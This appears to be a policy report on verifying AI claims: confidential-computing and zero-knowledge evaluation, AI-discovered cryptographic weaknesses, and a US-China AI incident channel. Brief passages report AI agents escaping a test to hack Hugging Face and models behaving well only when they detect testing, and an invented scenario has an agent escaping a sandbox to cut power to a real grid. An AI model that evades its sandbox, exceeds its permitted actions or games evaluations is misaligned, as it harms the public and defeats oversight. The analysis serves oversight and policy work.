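In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this method with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that neither organisation used real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own. The institute hosted five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, instead of its confidential tests.

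Each organisation kept its file on its own server and made a fake version with the same format. A researcher could use the fake model and questions to write the test without seeing the real ones. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on a machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, Nvidia's first AI chip to support confidential computing.

The researcher submitted the test code with rules about what could go into the enclave, what could come out and when the code could run. Anthropic and the institute each reviewed the code and rules, and signed all the code. They could verify the enclave through attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's and the institute's servers then sent the model and the questions to the enclave through an encrypted connection. The enclave ran the test, sent the result only to the researcher who had started it, and shut down.

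The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock icon that shows a website's connection is secure.

The trial showed that a company and a government institute could jointly approve a test and run it on a computer that neither had to trust, but not that either would risk a real secret this way. Asking GPT-2 five questions also provides no evidence about the safety of Claude. The researcher could see the full design of the model, which a developer would normally want to hide. A large model would need many chips, and the timing of the traffic between them might leak information.

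Harack wrote in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today". The trial's report is much more cautious and leaves scale for future work. OpenMined later acknowledged that the trial had missed its central goal of having two organisations protect their actual confidential material.

### A test with real secrets

OpenMined reached that goal with Google DeepMind in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27 that outsiders had tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their questions. The main partner was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works. AVERI used unpublished questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, which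 maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

The program itself was harder to handle than in 2024 because a developer's code for running a model also contains trade secrets. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data out of the enclave.

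Google could not fully do this. Some of its code used proprietary functions that AVERI couldn't inspect, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter because Google owned the cloud as well as the model being tested. An enclave is supposed to protect users as long as the machine's operator and the chip maker don't conspire, but here the operator had the most to gain from seeing the questions. Nothing suggests that Google looked, and AVERI got much better protection than a contract alone would have given it. But for a test that could block a release, the evaluator should insist on a cloud that the developer doesn't own.

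The model was also small enough to run on a single H100. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial on a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran it on eight chips and recorded its activations inside an enclave. The method could give evaluators some of the white-box access that companies rarely grant. But activations can reveal a lot about a model, so *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for such measurements and a limit on how much data can leave the enclave.

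### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without showing why. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. Ben hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

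For an AI model, the statement might be that a particular set of weights gets a particular score. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which the auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how the model responds to requests it should refuse. The developer then commits to the weights with a cryptographic seal similar to a hash. The auditor chooses the questions only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the model and sends the score with a proof, which the auditor can check without seeing the weights.

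The proof depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard for a cheat to solve, and on the equations correctly describing the model and the measurement, but it doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. It applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, and this copy may behave slightly differently from the original. The method keeps the model secret, but the developer sees the test questions, so the auditor can't keep them secret for reuse.

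The main difficulty is the amount of computation. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, and a single proof covering one run of it would involve more than a billion constraints, the equations that the proof must satisfy (Wang, 2026). In *NanoZK*, Wang instead proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes.

Liang and colleagues took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token passage, and less than half a second to check the proof. They timed these operations individually and did not prove a complete run. At that speed, proving a test with 1,000 such passages one after another would take about 36 hours. This might be acceptable for an occasional audit of a small model, but the largest models have more than a trillion parameters.

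*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that produces and verifies proofs in milliseconds. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The new method is faster, but it relies on an assumption about how easily models can be told apart, so its guarantee is not purely cryptographic.

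Proving how a developer trained a model is even harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

### What protected hardware costs

Enclaves slow computation far less, although estimates vary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with and without protection. Well-configured models lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their speed when answering requests, but standard software could lose 30 to 40 per cent. Training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 per cent. On a newer chip, *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured losses of 13 to 27 per cent when running models. Changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss in one common type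 of workload.

Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and they agree on the cause of the slowdown. Calculations inside the AI chip run at almost full speed, but encrypted traffic between the chip and the main processor is slow. Looking inside GLM-5.1 reduced performance more than ordinary use did because the measuring tool needs constant exchanges between the two. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33 to 38 per cent with the tool, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use.

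An evaluator can tolerate any of these slowdowns. A test that normally takes ten hours would take about 10.3 hours with a 3 per cent loss of speed and 13.7 hours with a 27 per cent loss. The slowdown matters more to a company that would have to run its whole service this way.

Model size is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a paper on an early prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, noted that protected hardware had limited support for models spread over several AI chips. In 2026, Yin and Wang ran enclaves with several connected chips, but attestation still didn't cover the software that manages the connections between them.

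### How the protection can fail

Researchers have repeatedly broken protected hardware. Some attacks require physical access and can expose keys or bypass attestation. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) warns that such attacks still work, although manufacturers consider them out of scope. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from an older AMD server chip using software alone. An attacker with such a secret could forge the statements everyone else relies on.

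The software can fail as well. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes 28 problems in an enclave system for WhatsApp, eight of them severe. The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its hashes, so an insider could have changed what the software did without changing the attestation. Trail of Bits also explains how these problems were fixed, but outsiders relying on the attestation alone would not have found them.

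An evaluator can refuse to use a chip with outdated software, but it can't take back questions it has already sent. How much this matters depends on who is trying to get them. Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly doubts that it would withstand every attack by a state. A Chinese institute would also have to trust Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies, not to help their government.

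### What outsiders can check today

These tools already work for some narrow claims.

| Claim | How to check it | What an outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| A company is using the same weights that an evaluator tested | Compare the hashes | That both hashes come from the weights actually in use |
| A model got a certain score on secret questions | Run the test in an enclave and check the attestation | The chip maker, the agreed software and the people with physical access to the machine |
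| A model got a certain score on questions chosen after the developer committed to its weights | Check a zero-knowledge proof, which is practical only for fairly small models | The cryptography and the equations that describe the test |
| Customers are using the model that an evaluator tested | Check attestations from the servers that answer them | The same as for any enclave |

The last check would fill a gap that can keep an audit at the lowest assurance level. It requires the company to run its service on attested machines. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described a design for such a service, intended mainly to protect Anthropic's model weights and its users' data.

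Few evaluations use these methods yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has agreed to develop private evaluations with OpenMined, and this work might help narrow the gap.

This technology cannot prove that a model is safe. An enclave can show that a model passed a test, but the test may be a poor one, or the model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. MLCommons warns users of its benchmark that "Performing well on the benchmark does not mean that your model is safe". Looking inside the model doesn't settle the question either. The UN board considers current methods inadequate for reliably verifying a frontier model's inner workings.

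Outsiders also cannot yet use these tools to confirm that a frontier training run left out forbidden data, or that a company has no stronger model elsewhere. Attestation covers only the machines that provide it, so finding hidden machines would require inspectors or some way of accounting for chips and computing power.

The same limit applies to Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research. An attested machine could record when the model first ran on it, but the record would not show whether a researcher had already used a copy on another machine.

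## The disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs let a company support a claim without revealing trade secrets. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a claim whose evidence was dangerous to publish. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Publishing the attacks would have proved the claim, but would also have given them to any criminal or intelligence service able to understand the mathematics.

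### From private reports to a joint statement

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the subject since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the testing institute CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

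The public learned of the weaknesses on December 2, when the NSA advised owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in use. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA added that these advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

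The agencies did not name the discoverers or the algorithms. They were not referring to papers Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, though this was unclear at first. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that settled who had made the discoveries.

| Subject | What the companies disclosed | What they withheld |
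|---|---|---|
| The discovery | Researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months" | The methods, the exact dates and the names of the models |
| The weaknesses | They are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms they affect |
| The danger | There is no immediate threat to the public, and the US post-quantum standards are unaffected | How much cheaper an attack becomes |
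| The government's part | The companies reported promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when | Who decided on each omission |

The companies also announced that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were adding safeguards to keep their models, including those used internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They were also bringing forward the move of their own systems to post-quantum standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

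That last promise is the easiest to check. A browser and a website agree on an encryption method each time they connect, so by next summer anyone will be able to test whether the companies' public servers offer a post-quantum one. Outsiders cannot see the companies' internal systems or the other steps. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) sorts the statement's claims into those a reader can check and those a reader must take on trust. It calls the statement disappointing because it "answers who and says almost nothing about what".

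### Proving an attack without publishing it

Much of the web's security relies on RSA or elliptic curves. Both depend on a calculation that is easy to do but impractically slow to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. A mathematical weakness is a faster way to do the reverse calculation, which for this example means recovering the primes from their product. No software patch can remove such a weakness, so users have to change algorithms.

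Outsiders can only guess which algorithm the companies weakened. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA's guidance flagged that there might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

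A cryptographic discovery can be important without making an attack practical. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, so a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. A method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be more than 200 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would finish in two weeks. The companies haven't disclosed where on this scale their discovery falls.

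A company that could recover private keys could prove it without explaining how. An outsider would generate a new pair of keys, give the company the public one and wait for it to return the private one. But this doesn't work if the attack requires too much computation to run in full, as VandeHei's account suggests these attacks do. The company could instead attack much shorter keys and show that it beat the best known method, but it would then have to name the algorithm, which would make a rival's search for the attack much shorter. A zero-knowledge proof that an attack exists has the same drawback, because its readers have to know which algorithm the attack targets.

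The joint statement did not include a hash of the full write-up, like those Anthropic published in April for unfixed software flaws. Including one would have been safe and taken little effort, though it would have proved nothing until the companies released the write-up.

### Why HAWK was easier

Anthropic had not faced this dilemma in July, when it published an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which confirm who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for post-quantum standards, but nobody was using it to protect anything, so Anthropic could publish the attack without exposing users. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described the attack. Claude Mythos Preview developed it in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

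The attack was also simple to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anthropic could share the code and let anyone test whether it recovered keys and signed real messages. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, as PostQuantum.com reported in September.

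The second result Anthropic published in July was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. This result is harder to check than the first because the attack is still far too slow to run, so someone has to verify the argument for how long it would take. Green notes that a computer can check a formal proof, but human experts still have to make sure the theorem means what its authors think it means. If the December weaknesses are also speed-ups of this kind, then even full publication would have left most readers relying on experts.

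In July, Anthropic's model had already produced a major attack that others could run, which makes the company more believable when it privately reports another in December.

### Reasons to believe the claim

Without the method, people had to judge the claim by who supported it and what those supporters did. The first piece of evidence is that two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, put their names to the same account, although each would have gained by exposing a false alarm from the other. This is good evidence, but weaker than the testimony of two independent witnesses, because both companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models and they wrote the statement together after consulting the same government. Outsiders also have only the companies' word that they made the discoveries separately.

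On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed part of the story, telling journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, which certainly has people who could check such a result. Whitehouse's statement is a second expert opinion only if they did check it, rather than relying on the American assessment.

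Official advice to switch standards may be the best evidence, because following it is expensive. The NSA told operators to list every use of vulnerable cryptography and to plan for replacing hardware that they can't update. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). However, the government already wanted everyone to switch because of quantum computers, and President Trump had signed an order in June to speed this up. Officials could therefore justify the same advice with a fairly minor discovery.

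Britain's response was more restrained. Whitehouse insisted that the NCSC's existing deadlines were not optional, but the agency did not bring them forward, and the deadline for the highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030. The NCSC may think an attack is years away, or it may doubt that anyone could move faster.

NIST (2026), which sets American civilian cryptography standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results "reported by Anthropic". Soghoian takes this phrase to mean only the published lattice papers, which would leave NIST's view of the secret findings unknown.

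The advice also gave away some of the secret. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA advised operators to find and remove several methods, including some that websites widely use. Valsorda's guess came from this kind of clue. Officials could hardly avoid giving such clues, since people can't stop using an algorithm without being told which one.

Disclosing so little also had drawbacks. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush an upgrade that needs careful testing and take important systems offline in the process. Academic cryptographers might have calmed people, but most kept quiet, and Soghoian understands that those who had been briefed were sworn to secrecy.

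### The reported pause

The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted any further work to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with it.

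Two anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Google had also paused in November. One of them said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. The NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

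The NSA disputes at least part of the reports of a pause request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), published on December 8. VandeHei had also heard of the request but could not tell whether every company had complied. Sam Altman did not confirm a pause, but told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees it. Some kind of request seems likely because three news organisations with their own sources reported one, but its exact terms are unknown.

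The case for a pause rests largely on the risk of theft, since results that have not been produced cannot be stolen. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, made the opposite case in Fortune on December 4. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptography also gets stronger when people try to break it. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) adds that Goldwasser did not think the recent findings showed that current encryption was failing. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the Fortune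 article in their joint statement to support their view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. They had discussed the statement with the government, and this was about as close as they came in it to criticising the NSA.

Goldwasser seems to have the stronger argument, mainly because of the timing. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap in code-breaking were the same, which nobody has shown, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of it. The companies need until mid-2027 to change their systems and much of the world will take longer, so no plausible pause would last until all the defenders have finished.

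A pause also stops researchers from testing the new algorithms. In July, in a passage that Willison quoted, Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at public code-breaking, because the world is now choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. A flaw found now does much less harm than one found after everyone has switched. This argument is weaker for research that stays secret, but even secret tests could give NIST reason not to approve a bad standard.

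Restricting the research to a small team working with the NSA is easier to defend than stopping it completely, because the work would continue and fewer people could leak it. But the team's members might be unable to warn anyone without the agency's consent. Reuters' second source said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

### How governments without a briefing might read it

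A government that was not briefed has to rely on press releases, which it has reasons to distrust. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. It learned of the weaknesses before the public did, had a say in what the companies disclosed, and reportedly wants to see future findings first. The American agencies' joint statement of December 2 also emphasizes US leadership in AI and threats from "our adversaries".

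Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the United States meant to exploit the weaknesses while other countries were still vulnerable. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later, and a foreign government would assume that the NSA does the same. Switching algorithms protects future messages but not those already recorded. The reported pause might not reassure Chinese officials either, because research that continues only in a team coordinating with the NSA looks more like a weapons programme than restraint.

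On the other hand, an agency that only wanted to read other people's messages would have kept quiet. By warning everyone, the United States gave its targets a reason to protect themselves. It is also telling the owners of its own classified networks to adopt post-quantum algorithms, which makes it less likely that the United States knows of a serious flaw in those algorithms.

A suspicious government can act without settling the question. Suppose an attack using the weakness would cost it 20 times as much as switching early. Switching early is then worthwhile if the government thinks the chance of such an attack is more than 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but switching early only brings forward a change that quantum computers would require anyway. Even a government that thinks Washington is probably exaggerating may therefore follow the advice, perhaps with algorithms of its own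 choosing.

China would probably also start looking for the weakness itself. The companies revealed that a mathematical shortcut exists and that AI models can find it, so a search now carries much less risk of finding nothing. The announcement may have made computer users safer while speeding up a code-breaking race between governments. Washington could have used the incident channel it agreed with Beijing in September to explain what it would and would not do with the findings, but China would have had no way to check that explanation.

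Soghoian argues for briefing cryptographers and letting them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. Including respected cryptographers from countries outside the American alliance would help more, though more people could then leak the method. Anthropic and OpenAI could also promise to release their findings by a stated date. That date would have to be years away, because some devices can't change their cryptography without new hardware.

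## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

In December 2026, the channel that Washington could have used to explain the cryptographic discoveries to Beijing consisted of little more than a sentence in two official statements. The two governments had agreed on it in September, after more than two years of occasional contact about AI that had produced little beyond one short declaration on nuclear weapons.

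### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

At their last meeting, that November, Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words Lonergan quotes. Neither could check the other's command systems, and the promise probably required no change to either country's plans. But it set one requirement for one decision, which makes it more specific than anything the two countries have agreed on AI since.

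President Trump returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments. An assessment published that month by Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage.

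By September the Americans were interested more specifically in cooperating on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

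China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026)). Economic officials were therefore negotiating a warning system for security incidents. They had the advantage of already meeting regularly, but they don't run power grids, cyber defences or armies. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman suggested asking the responsible department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

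### Two texts of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25. The White House published its account of the results late that night, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the passage on AI. The last two rows of the table come from a separate Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes.

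| Subject | White House | Chinese government | What the two could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Whether both names cover the same systems |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" | Whether it already exists |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same | Nothing |
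| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Whether an earlier contact would count |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident |
| Human control | Nothing in this passage | "AI must be kept under human control" | Whether the United States agreed to this |
| Misuse | Nothing in this passage | The two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" | Whether this commits either side to act |

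Most of these differences would be harmless in an ordinary communiqué. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so its term and China's ought to cover the same systems. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use its term. The Chinese government then published a text that didn't use it. Within a day, the two governments' records already differed on a point that was easy to settle.

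The more serious gap is that neither government's text defines an incident, names an office to receive warnings or sets a time limit for sending them.

### The exchange due in November

In early October a Chinese state-media account called Yuyuan Tantian published a more detailed agenda, which Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces. It cited people involved on the Chinese side as saying that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November. The two countries would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The account also called for more countries to have a voice.

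The American agenda overlapped with this. In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports that he said the channel was still being set up. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that conversations had taken place "at a technical level" but that "we don't have anything to announce" (Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

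Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and accounts of the meeting are hard to reconcile. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later Bessent described a much larger result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

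If Bessent was right, the two countries had extended the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to warfare in general. But the scope he described was less clear than that of the 2024 sentence, because he spoke of "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, of "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target would break a rule about any military decision, but might not break one about major actions. The Chinese account, from Xinhua, doesn't mention a military agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

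No public record shows that the dialogue itself met in November. On November 24, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed November as the date of the next session. By early December, neither government had announced a session, a list of participants or a result.

The officials may have met privately. The White House could also argue that Rubio's technical conversations were the "exchange" it had promised. Beijing would find that harder to argue, because Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had announced a "next round". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two governments kept their promise to talk by a certain date, which should have been the easiest part of the agreement to check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

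### What counts as an incident

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents and addressed it in a short agreement in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of three kinds of event if they could create a risk of nuclear war: accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation; unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems; and signs of interference with those systems. Because the threshold was the risk of war, a government had to report even an accident that hurt nobody if the other side might misread it.

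For AI, the only public description of which incidents would count is Bessent's word "serious". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models. It's not obvious which models count as a side's own. Anyone can download the Chinese company Moonshot's open models. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not know about it, but Washington might still blame China, since Bessent has already complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

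The two governments may also disagree about which harms matter. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. Chinese officials could therefore expect a warning if an American model spread political material banned in China, but an American official would be very unlikely to report that as an accident.

### An invented intrusion

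Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a simulated power grid. The agent escapes onto the internet, mistakes a real Chinese grid for part of the exercise and opens the circuit breakers at several substations. Half a million people lose power for an hour.

No AI agent is known to have done this, but parts of the story have already happened. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test; Lim and Kok count 700 of them. Mythos 5 was too quick to assume that its targets were simulated.

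Beijing would probably learn of the incident before Washington. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious cyber incident, and engineers might soon trace the traffic to American servers. The company might take days to realise what its agent had done. California's law would then generally give it 15 days to report the incident to the state, rather than to the White House.

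Now suppose the company is unusually quick and the White House hears about the incident the same day. Nobody has died, the power is back and the company has shut the agent down, so American officials decide it isn't serious enough for the channel. Chinese officials consider any intrusion into their grid from American servers serious, and they wait for a message that never comes.

What Chinese officials conclude from US silence depends on what they thought the channel was for. They might initially assume that 20 per cent of such intrusions are deliberate, and that the United States would report 90 per cent of accidents like this one but would never report an attack. Out of 100 intrusions, they would then expect 20 attacks, all unreported, and 80 accidents, eight of them unreported. An unreported intrusion would therefore be an attack in 20 cases out of 28, or 71 per cent. If the two countries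 were already close to a conflict over Taiwan and the officials started from 50 per cent, silence would raise their estimate to 91 per cent.

The Chinese officials' arithmetic is correct, but they wrongly assumed that Washington would report this kind of incident. Washington never considered it reportable, so its silence provides no information. Without a channel, the officials would have had no reason to expect a message, and their estimate would have stayed at 20 per cent. A channel with an undefined reporting threshold can therefore be more dangerous than no channel.

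A message would help, though perhaps not by much. If an attacker would falsely claim an accident half the time, then out of the same 100 intrusions China would receive 72 honest messages and ten false ones, so a message would lower the suspected chance of an attack from 20 to 12 per cent. To be more convincing, it would have to include information a real attacker would want to keep secret, such as the addresses of the servers the agent used, the passwords it had stolen and a way to shut it out. This would be a costly signal, because sending that information would ruin a real attack.

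### Staff, messages and authentication

Somebody has to be on duty to send and receive these warnings. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Officers staff them around the clock and use them mostly for routine notices about missiles and inspections. Neither the United States nor China has publicly named an equivalent office for AI. The US Treasury negotiated the channel, but the NSA and the testing institute CAISI know far more about what a model can do.

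Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents would help both governments establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that the plan gives private companies no role. In the invented example, only the company can say what the agent was doing and whether copies are still running, so a duty officer who can't reach its engineers at night would have little to tell Beijing.

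The two governments would also need a fixed form for messages, with every term translated in advance. They already use different names for the technology, and an emergency is a bad time to argue over a word such as "autonomous". A first message could be short:

- when the incident began and which systems it affects;
- which model and company appear to be responsible, and how sure the sender is;
- whether the AI is still active and how to block it;
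- what the sender has done, and when it will write again.

The receiver must be able to tell that a message is real, because an AI agent that can enter a grid might also be able to forge an official's email or voice. In 1963 the Americans and Soviets encrypted hotline messages with one-time tapes, strips of random characters that each government delivered to the other through its embassy. This method let them communicate securely without revealing their better ciphers. Its security also didn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, which looks wise after the discoveries of December 2026. A modern channel could sign messages with a post-quantum algorithm and keep a one-time system as a backup.

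Finally, each side needs to know what the other will do after a warning. The receiver might acknowledge it within 30 minutes. The sender might then shut down the AI, preserve its records and send a second report within a few hours, while both governments refrain from retaliating. Waiting would be risky for the victim if the attack was real, so the pause should be short and end at once if the intrusion continues after the sender claims to have stopped it.

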